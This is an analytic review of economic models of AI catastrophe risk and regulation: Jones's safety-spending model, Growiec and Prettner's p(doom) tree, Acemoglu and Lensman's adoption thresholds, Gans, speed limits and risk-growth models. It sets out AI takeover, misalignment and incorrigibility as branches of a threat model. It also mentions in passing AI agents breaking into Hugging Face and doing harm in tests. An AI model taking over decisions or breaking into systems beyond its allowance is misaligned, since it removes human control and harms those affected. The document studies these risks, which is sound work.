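Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life, the answer is 1.8%.

In his full model, Jones assumes that some of the risk remains however much people spend, and that the rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises. He draws the inputs at random 10 million times, with every value in an input's range equally likely. He keeps risk aversion fixed at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

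| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable share that one year's output would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the central values, the best amount is 15.8% of output a year for ten years. Across the simulations, the average is 8.1%.

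| Simulation | Average best share of output | Runs where spending nothing is best | Runs where at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk anywhere from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

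Years × effectiveness per year's output × value of removing the removable risk < 1

Effectiveness in this formula is the third input in the table of ranges. The central values give 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3, so people should spend. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and they should spend nothing. If the initial risk stays at 1% but the spending is five times less effective, the product is 0.6 and they should still spend nothing.

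In his January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1% of output optimal in most scenarios. In the March draft, he said that such spending "can be justified", which suits such uncertain inputs. Jones chose the input ranges himself, so although 65% of runs support spending, this does not mean there is a 65% chance that spending is right.

### A problem with the ten years

The recommended amounts look too large by Jones's own figures. He values removing all of the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's output. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would use 1.58 years' output and remove only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's output. People would therefore pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

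The likely reason is a mismatch of units in the March draft. The equation for risk includes ten years of spending, but the equation for welfare appears to include only one year of its cost. If both cover ten years, the factor of 10 drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The central case then gives about 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The 1.8% from the shorter calculation becomes the total for the decade, or 0.18% a year.

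Jones's larger numbers can still be right if the risk is higher. With the cost counted for all ten years, an extinction risk of 10% instead of 1% would justify spending 15.8% a year, and a risk of 5% would justify 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Those estimates would support spending on the scale he proposes if they apply to the next decade. If the risk is 1%, spending that much needs a different justification, such as the welfare of future generations or much more effective safety work.

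The $100,000 calculation does not have this problem, because it estimates only the value of removing the risk. The published chapter opens with this calculation and repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified in most of the cases modelled.

### Five outcomes in *The Economics of p(doom)*

Jones's models have one kind of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first set out a tree of possible futures. It has four branching points, each with a probability:

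- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂: the AI takes over the main decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its goals are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

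There are five outcomes. Without transformative AI, growth continues much as before. If it arrives but does not take over, growth is somewhat faster. If it takes over, the result is lasting abundance, immediate catastrophe or delayed catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, is

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

They describe five ways in which an AI takeover could end badly. The AI might ignore human welfare altogether, or pursue too narrow or too broad a version of it. Growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed until they are lethal. Or the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on it.

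Similar values of p(doom) can describe very different bets. The table uses three of their illustrative sets of probabilities.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Catastrophe | Lasting abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

A person who knows only that the risk is "about 20%" therefore cannot say whether it is worth taking.

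In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. This assumption creates the trade-off between explosive growth and the danger of a takeover. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth becomes many times faster without a takeover. If that is possible, people could have much of the gain while avoiding the danger that Growiec and Prettner want to price.

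### Why their planner accepts so little risk

In the paper's main case, the discount rate is 3%, safe AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and η is 1.5. The social planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, which conflicts with the paper's table and summary.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. With η = 1, the limits are 45% and 42 years.

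The 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's tables, even though growth is three times as fast. Most of the gap comes from how the two papers value a year of life. Jones adjusts the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant and set welfare to zero at the subsistence level, so the value of life depends on how far above that level people live today.

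Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so for a person who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would be $1 a year. The next table shows how this affects the value of life, along with the acceptable risk recalculated using Jones's value.

| η | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest risk accepted | Largest risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
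|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

With η = 1.5, the person on $47,000 would value a year of life at about $20 million, whereas Jones uses $250,000, based on the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide range of parameters. They varied growth, discounting and risk aversion, but using a more ordinary value of life raises the acceptable risk in their main case more than 50-fold.

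The number here comes from the units in which the model measures consumption. Extinction may be far worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which could justify a very high value, but that is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

### Two hazards that rise with consumption

Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that builds up as the economy grows. They try two functional forms, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence:

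Hazard = ε × log C

Hazard = m × (1 − e^(−0.00005 × (C − 1)))

Under the first, the hazard has no upper limit and rises by the same amount every year if consumption grows at a steady rate. Under the second, the hazard cannot exceed m, and with 30% growth it is nearly constant within a decade.

In the main case, they report that the planner would never accept AI with the first hazard, but would accept it with the second if m is no more than about 0.009% a year. "Never" here means that the acceptable ε was too small for their numerical method to find. Solving the same equation by hand gives an ε of about 0.000004, so the hazard starts at 0.004% a year and reaches 0.017% after a century. This is close to what the planner accepts with the second form, so the choice of functional form has a smaller effect than the reported results suggest.

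The choice of form changes how long humanity can expect to last. At these limits, it is about 1,100 years with the first form and 11,000 with the second. This difference hardly matters to a planner who discounts at 3%, because a loss 500 years from now has less than a millionth of the weight of one today. It matters much more at a discount rate of 0.2%, where the first hazard has to start at about one-fifteenth of the ceiling on the second.

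Both equations leave out safety work that lowers the hazard as society gets richer, which other economists treat as central.

### What people would give up for certainty

If nobody can stop AI, economists can ask what share of their consumption people would give up every year, forever, to guarantee the good outcome. Growiec and Prettner answer this only for η = 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse AI or give up nearly everything.

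| Danger to remove | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance that surviving AI causes extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| As in the previous row, but with both chances at 1% | 25% |

The percentages are high partly because the people paying expect consumption to grow by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of consumption is back at the original level after about seven years.

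Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", citing an estimate that spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk was about $50 million in 2020. Their model does not quite establish this, because it contains no link between spending and risk. It gives the most that people would pay to remove a danger completely, and safety research may remove only a small part of it. But in their main case with η = 1, cutting the immediate risk by even one in a million is worth about 0.002% of consumption a year, or roughly $1.2 billion if the world consumes $60 trillion a year. Spending much more than $50 million is therefore justified even under very pessimistic assumptions about effectiveness, but spending a quarter of consumption is not.

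### The probabilities are opinions

None of these models estimates the chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner collect figures that range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. They know of no expert estimates of p₁ to p₄, so they made up values that reproduce each person's total.

Jones answers this objection in much the same way as Growiec and Prettner. All three calculate how high the probability could be before people should refuse, without claiming to know what it is. This is a sensible use of a model, because a threshold can settle a question even when the probability is very uncertain, if all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of it. Here they often fall on both sides. With η = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's limit is 4.9%. A group of trained forecasters whom Growiec and Prettner cite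 put the risk at 0.38%, while the survey medians are 5% and 10%.

The thresholds also depend on η, and economists' evidence on η comes from individuals. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may not behave like an average person. Evolutionary theory suggests that people should be more averse to a risk shared by everyone than to an equal risk that each faces separately. But the decision may fall to a few heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition leaves them no choice. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the log case may describe that situation better. This might help predict what will happen, but it doesn't justify a benevolent planner adopting the executives' risk tolerance.

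### From small risks to everyone's death

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk seems reasonable at 1%, but at 50% it gives $5 million a person, which most people could never pay. A welfare formula avoids this by counting each further cut in consumption as a larger loss than the last. The next table compares the simple multiplication with the share of consumption that people would give up permanently under Jones's formula with η = 2.

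| Risk of extinction removed | Simple multiplication | Welfare formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

The two methods give similar results for risks up to about 1%, so Jones's $100,000 figure is reasonable as far as affordability is concerned. For higher estimates of AI risk, only the second method makes sense, but its results depend on the shape of the formula far outside the range where anyone has observed people's choices.

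Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, because the survivors of an ordinary disaster can rebuild, raise children and remember the dead. The amount people will pay for their own safety leaves out most of this, so using the value of a statistical life to price extinction probably understates the loss. The $10 million is also an American figure, and a world average based on what people can afford to pay would be lower.

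### Do future people count?

Jones's spending model leaves out future generations to show that people who care only about themselves already have reason to spend, so the case does not depend on a disputed moral view. When he gives weight to future people equal in number to those alive now, the best share to spend in his central case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. The calculation still has the problem with the ten years, but preventing extinction is clearly worth more if extinction would destroy more of what people care about.

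In Jones's simplest model, neither the size of the population nor the discount rate affects the decision to accept AI. Future people would lose their lives if AI went wrong, but they would also share the gains if it went well, and in this model the two effects cancel.

In his second model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI lengthens life. If AI only raises consumption, giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious. With η = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and this limit approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

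The 91% comes mainly from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean more people in every later generation, and with almost no discounting their numbers dominate the total. He checks this with a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a fixed number of births. In that world, halving the death rate doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is about 50%. Both results assume that a larger population is better in proportion to its size. Someone who cares about how well people live, and not how many there are, has no reason to accept either number.

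Growiec and Prettner mostly use average welfare, which avoids this effect. They accept that AI might reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, but reply that AI is probably a much larger threat than those it could remove. This is a reasonable answer about extinction risks, but it does not address Jones's point about ordinary deaths, whose rate of 1% a year is far higher than any plausible background risk of extinction.

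In a follow-up, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that extinction risk also weakens the incentive to prevent it, because people who may have no future become more impatient. For illustration, suppose a planner discounts at 3% a year and expects nothing of value after extinction. Cutting the annual risk of extinction from 1% to zero raises the value of the future by a third, but the same one-point cut from 10% to 9% raises it by only 8%. In Martin and Pindyck's example of five catastrophes, each extra danger made it more worthwhile to prevent the others because people survived to suffer the combined losses, whereas an extra extinction risk makes it less likely that anyone will be alive to benefit.

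### Waiting as a third choice

In Jones's first model, the only choices at any moment are to run the AI or to stop. He notes that delaying until safety research has lowered the risk may be better, even when the risk is already below his limit. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include such a pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it settle on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected model, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

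## How fast should a risky technology be adopted?

A pause like the one in Houlden's model applies to everyone at once. But many feared harms from AI, such as disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks that disrupt production, fall short of extinction and depend on how widely people use the technology. To limit these harms, a society can let some industries use AI and make others wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the main model of this choice.

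### A possible disaster with no way back

Their economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one. Both improve over time, the new one faster. The new technology may also have seriously harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" reveals them at an unknown date, and every sector that is still using the technology then causes damage each year:

Damage in a sector = d × N

N is what the sector produces with the new technology, and d is a multiple that differs between sectors. Total damage therefore rises as more sectors use the technology and as it becomes more capable. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the link between capability and damage by pointing out that an AI that writes better also produces more damaging disinformation.

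In this model, some sectors can return to the old technology after a disaster, while the rest are stuck with the new one forever. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. The planner is risk-neutral, so it is cautious only because sectors could get stuck.

The date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have switched to the technology. Slower adoption therefore reduces the damage from a disaster but not its probability, and people learn about the danger just by waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, the danger becomes apparent at a rate of 5% a year. A dangerous technology would then have a 61% chance of showing no sign of danger for ten years, so ten years without such a sign would reduce the 20% to 13%.

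### When a sector should switch

The planner switches a sector to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the two technologies start out equally productive, the rule is

N − O > p × h × s × [O / (r − g_O) + (d − 1) × N / (r − g_N)]

O is what the sector produces with the old technology. On the right, p is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, h is the yearly rate at which a real danger comes to light, and s is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology. The brackets contain the resulting loss, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the damage in excess of its new output. Both continue forever, so dividing each by the discount rate r minus its own growth rate gives its present value.

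In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set r at 4%, g_O at 2%, h at 5% and s at 50%, and spread d evenly between 1 and 5. They start p at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. They try 2.6% and 3.8% for g_N, based on a forecast of how much AI and other automation could add to US growth.

In a sector with d = 3 and the slower-growing technology, switching after 20 quiet years would add 13% to output, but the expected loss would equal 44% of output, so the sector should wait. After 35 quiet years, the gain and the expected loss both equal 23% of output, and the sector should switch. The table applies the rule to all sectors.

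| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors using it, if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly because at first the new technology is hardly better than the old one and the probability of danger, p, is at its highest. Adoption then speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to p, so each time p halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much net damage in the next sector to switch.

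Whether adoption accelerates depends on how the sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) considers sectors that face the same damage but gain different amounts from the technology. In that case, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the table, adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier but falls behind after about 22 years. It reaches every sector after 59 years, compared with 43 for the slower-growing technology.

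The best level of adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, because damage grows along with the technology. Each dollar of yearly net damage has a present value of $71 at 2.6% growth and $500 at 3.8%. Delay also matters less when growth nearly cancels out discounting, because most of the benefits then lie in the distant future.

The size of this effect depends on extreme assumptions. At 3.8% growth, half of the $500 comes from damage more than 340 years after the disaster, so this result requires some sectors to remain unable to replace a harmful technology for centuries. The model also does not work when growth exceeds the discount rate, because total welfare would then be infinite. That rules out the 30% growth in Growiec and Prettner's main case.

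The result also requires damage to be larger than the sector's output and to grow in proportion to it. The abstract of the 2023 working paper of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* did not mention the size of the damage, and the published version added the word "large". If damage is smaller than output, faster growth means the technology should be adopted faster. The same is true if damage is a fixed amount, because output eventually exceeds it. With fixed damage and the other numbers unchanged, the appendix's equation gives full adoption after about 10 years at 3.8% growth and 21 years at 2.6%.

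Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. This seems right for hacking and disinformation. It is less convincing for their example of schools, because pupils can lose only so much learning.

### What the damage thresholds do

The switching rule can be rewritten as a damage threshold, which is the value of d below which a sector should already be using the new technology:

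Threshold = 1 + (r − g_N) × [(1 − O/N) / (p × h × s) − (O/N) / (r − g_O)]

After 30 years without a disaster, the threshold for the slower-growing technology is 2.2, so sectors with d below 2.2 should have switched and the others should still be waiting.

Firms use the same formula but compare the threshold with the damage they bear themselves, which is usually less than the damage to society. Acemoglu and Lensman derive the effect on adoption in Proposition 6. In their example, a firm bears only the square root of d, so a firm in a sector with d = 4 acts as though d were 2. The firms' threshold, measured by damage to society, is therefore the square of the planner's. After 30 quiet years it is 4.7 instead of 2.2, and 92% of sectors have switched when only 29% should have. Firms reach full adoption after just over 30 years instead of 43.

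Under Proposition 6, the firms' adoption threshold also rises faster than the planner's wherever firms bear less than a dollar of each extra dollar of damage. When damage is 4.7, they bear about 23 cents, so their threshold rises more than four times as fast. Because firms here bear a smaller part of each extra dollar as damage grows, their threshold also accelerates more sharply, so the most harmful sectors switch in quick succession.

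Firms may even adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last.

Acemoglu and Lensman consider two remedies. One is a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the firm does not bear:

Tax = p × h × s × (d − damage borne by the firm) × N / (r − g_N)

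For a sector with d = 4 after 30 quiet years, the tax is 19% of output with the slower-growing technology and 132%, effectively a ban, with the faster-growing one. A uniform tax across sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which firms switch. The other remedy is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the rest from adopting the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox is better than no regulation whenever firms bear less than the full damage.

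### Learning by waiting or by using

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harm. In an example with invented numbers, full use of AI brings benefits of $100 billion in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful, in which case full use also does $400 billion of harm per period. Partial use scales down both the benefits and the harm, and there is no discounting. The expected gain from full use is then $20 billion per period.

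A two-period example illustrates Acemoglu and Lensman's argument. Suppose that people learn whether AI is harmful after one period, however much they use it, and that nobody can stop using AI once they have started. Full use from the beginning is worth $40 billion over the two periods. Waiting brings nothing in the first period but leaves an 80% chance of gaining $100 billion in the second, which is worth $80 billion. Waiting is therefore better, even though AI already looks worthwhile.

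Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use. If AI is harmful, using it at a share x of its full extent reveals the harm with probability x. People who wait learn nothing, so the value of waiting falls from $80 billion to $20 billion. If no harm appears in the first period, they move to full use in the second. The expected total, in billions of dollars, has four parts:

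- 20x from the first period
- 80 in the second period if AI is safe
- −60 × (1 − x) if AI is harmful and nobody has noticed
- −60x² if people have noticed but cannot stop

The sum is 20 + 80x − 60x², which reaches its maximum of about $47 billion when x is two-thirds. The next table gives the best first-period share under each assumption and adds a case in which AI is 28% likely to be harmful.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Can people stop using it? | Best share if time reveals the harm | Best share if only use reveals the harm |
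|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0% | 67% |
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 28% | No | 0% | 43% |
| 28% | Yes | 0% | 100% |

(Some of the formulas in Gans's 2024 draft do not follow from the payoffs it sets out, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

At a 28% chance of harm, AI has an expected loss of $12 billion a period, so people who could not learn anything would never use it. But if they can stop later and only use reveals the harm, they should use it fully from the start, because they lose $12 billion on average in the first period and have a 72% chance of gaining $100 billion in the second. If time alone would reveal the harm, they should not use it at all in the first period. The two papers reach opposite conclusions in this case because they differ on one assumption, whether use or time reveals the harm.

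The right assumption probably differs from one harm to another. Gans thinks laboratory testing works for products such as drugs, where the process in the laboratory resembles the one outside. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms of this kind. Acemoglu and Lensman had already argued that people can come to recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The break-ins of 2026 support their view in the case of hacking, because AI agents did real harm during their developers' own tests.

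Gans's model may also understate how useful small trials are. In the model, using AI at 5% of its full extent has only a 5% chance of revealing the harm. If a trial of that size always revealed it, the first case in the table would be worth $78 billion, almost as much as when the truth comes out by itself. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends this kind of policy, with more small-scale experiments and no pause in development. Gans reports that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a similar form of "beta testing" in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and find that firms generally have less incentive to test than society would want.

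Preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. In the illustration, stopping a harmful AI saves $300 billion a period. If better cybersecurity or social insurance halved the harm to $200 billion, stopping would save only $100 billion, and people would have less reason to use AI early just to learn about its harms.

### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm. The firm and a regulator both learn which it is as the scale increases and as time passes, and the firm may know more. The firm is too willing to gamble, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

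The regulator can choose from a wide range of taxes and caps, but does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The cap changes as the regulator learns more, and the firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap.

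In the worst case, the firm knows no more than the regulator, so the regulator can do no better than to cap adoption at the level it would choose itself. A better-informed firm might stop below the cap because it has bad news. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, any news bad enough to stop the firm would also make society want it to stop. The cap therefore prevents reckless adoption while leaving the firm free to act on bad news.

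In the two-period illustration, suppose only use reveals harm, nobody can stop, and the risk is 20%. A firm that kept all the gains but bore only half of any net loss would use AI fully at once, which is worth $40 billion to society. Capping use at two-thirds of the full level in the first period would raise that value to $47 billion.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would stick to the policy. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. For example, a regulator that planned to tax growth below the cap could later be better off dropping the tax.

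Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model so that safety research or new laws can turn a bad technology into a good one, though this becomes harder at larger scales. Slower growth then gives people time to fix problems as well as discover them. They describe the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

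### If nobody knows the size of the damage

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner knows the damage d for every sector. Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors object to this in *Dark Speculation*, asking how anyone would estimate such damage and whether policymakers could ever do so before it happens. The model cannot resolve either question because it takes d as an input.

The objection applies to using the threshold more than to calculating it. The formula for the threshold contains no estimate of damage, and a regulator only needs to know whether each sector's d is above or below the result. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that regulators need some knowledge of the damage, and consider this reasonable because the EU's AI Act already sorts uses of AI by risk. That helps with harms that people can name in advance. Carpenter and his co-authors are more concerned about harms that nobody has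 thought of. Doctors who test a new drug know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they mainly need to find out how often it occurs. With advanced AI, nobody can write a full list of what might go wrong. (Their own proposal is for insurers to price detailed written scenarios.)

Large errors in estimating the damage, d, substantially change when a sector should switch. With the slower-growing technology, a sector with d = 5 should switch after about 43 years without a disaster, and one with d = 50 after about 81. A regulator who mistook a d of 50 for 5 would let the sector switch almost four decades too early.

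The case for starting slowly can hold without a precise estimate of the harm, provided that time reveals the harm and some sectors could get stuck with damage greater than their output. Uncertainty about the size of the harm can even strengthen the case. Suppose again that AI brings $100 billion a period, has a 20% chance of being harmful and is impossible to stop using once adopted, and that the future after the first period counts ten times as much as that period. If a harmful AI would certainly do $80 billion of damage a period, it would still be worth using. Full use at once is then worth $924 billion, compared with $840 billion for waiting. Now suppose the damage from a harmful AI still averages $80 billion, but has a 10% chance of being $800 billion and is otherwise zero. Full use at once is still worth $924 billion, but waiting is now worth $980 billion because people can decide not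 to use AI if they learn that the damage would be $800 billion. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same point about their model, where any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay even if the expected damage is small.

The conclusion that firms adopt too quickly also holds for damage of any size, as long as firms bear only part of it and may be unable to switch back. Setting the right tax rate requires an estimate of the damage, because the rate is proportional to the part that firms do not bear. A sandbox requires less information, because a regulator may be able to identify the most dangerous sectors without estimating the monetary value of the danger. Slower adoption of a faster-growing technology is much harder to defend, because this requires knowing that the damage is large and that it keeps pace with the technology's growth.

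Gans's case for rapid use also depends on the size of the harm. In the two-period illustration, if people can stop using AI and can discover the harm only by using it, immediate full use is worthwhile when AI is less than 40% likely to be harmful. This assumes a harm of $400 billion a period. If the harm is $4 trillion a period, the limit falls to about 5%. Someone who cannot tell which harm figure is closer to the truth has no basis for full use at a risk of 20%, although a small trial could still make sense.

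The guarantee for speed limits holds when the regulator is uncertain about what the firm knows and wants, but not when it is uncertain about the damage. To set the cap, Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has to know the damage function, meaning how much society would lose at each scale if the technology turned out to be bad.

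## Does the risk at a given level of AI capability stay the same?

In the basic version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the harm that a technology would do at each scale stays the same over time. So do Jones's hazard and the damage curve in DICE. This assumption is hard to believe for AI. A system that can write cyberattacks becomes less dangerous once defenders have used similar systems to fix vulnerabilities in their software. Safety researchers also learn how to test and control systems of a given strength. Other changes raise the risk. A system that one company guards today may run on thousands of private servers in two years, and competitors who catch up may take fewer precautions than the leader.

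Whether it is safer to reach a dangerous capability later depends on which of these changes is fastest, and on whether the danger comes from developing the capability or from living with it afterwards.

### Step risk and state risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished step risks from state risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A step risk comes with each new advance, such as training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody has seen before. A state risk lasts as long as the world is in a dangerous state, such as one in which systems of that strength are running. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

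Suppose AI development takes 18 months to pass through a dangerous range. The state hazard is 1% a month, and the advances add a fixed total hazard, however long they take. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

| Path | Hazard from the state | Hazard from the steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.18 | 0.18 | 30% |
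| Half speed, 36 months | 0.36 | 0.18 | 42% |
| Double speed, 9 months | 0.09 | 0.18 | 24% |
| 12-month pause, nothing learned | 0.30 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 12-month pause at the start, research cuts all later hazard by 60% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 20% |

If nobody learns anything along the way, going slower adds state risk and does not reduce step risk, so anyone who intends to pass through every level of capability should move quickly. Delay helps only if the hazard at a given capability falls over time.

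### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a general argument on this effect. Their driver is the overall level of technology, of which AI is one part. In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on that level, so

Cumulative hazard = sum over all technology levels of (hazard at that level × time spent there)

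Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of capability. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of growth. If the hazard falls quickly enough for its sum over time to be finite, faster growth lowers the total risk, even when it raises the hazard for the next few years. Stopping is the worst choice in this version, because it keeps the hazard at its current level permanently.

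That version gives no reason for the hazard to fall. In the fuller one, a social planner can pay for safety:

Hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on measures such as pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The exponent α sets how fast technology raises the hazard, and β sets how fast giving up consumption lowers it. In the numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it also halves.

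While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1 and spends nothing on safety. As in Jones's models, survival becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and eventually the planner starts spending on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a path Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

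The table shows their example, which assumes 2% growth, 2% discounting and a risk aversion, η, of 1.5. They also assume that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure often used in climate economics, and choose δ̄ to match it.

| Years from now | Possible consumption (today = 1) | Share consumed | Actual consumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
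| 125 | 12 | 29% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 8.5% | 7.6 | 0.07% |

The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. More than 90% of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, during the slow decline. Suddenly jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years at roughly today's hazard. Permanently doubling the growth rate would halve the time spent at every level, which alone would raise the chance of survival to about 80%.

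In this model's safe future, people give up more than two-thirds of their potential consumption a century after the hazard peaks, and they still face the same yearly hazard as today.

### Where the growth argument breaks down

The result holds only if β is greater than α and η is greater than 1. If β is not greater than α, people can keep the hazard down only by letting their consumption shrink towards zero. If η equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow for its sum over time to be finite. If η is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and faster growth can bring it forward.

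The most important condition for AI is that safety keeps pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with the calendar, at a pace that nobody can speed up. Adding a coefficient of 0.1 to their formula gives

Hazard = 0.1 × A / (1 + t)²

If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. With an exponent of 1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. AI could resemble this case if legislatures, inspectors or safety researchers need years to do their work and more money would not speed it up.

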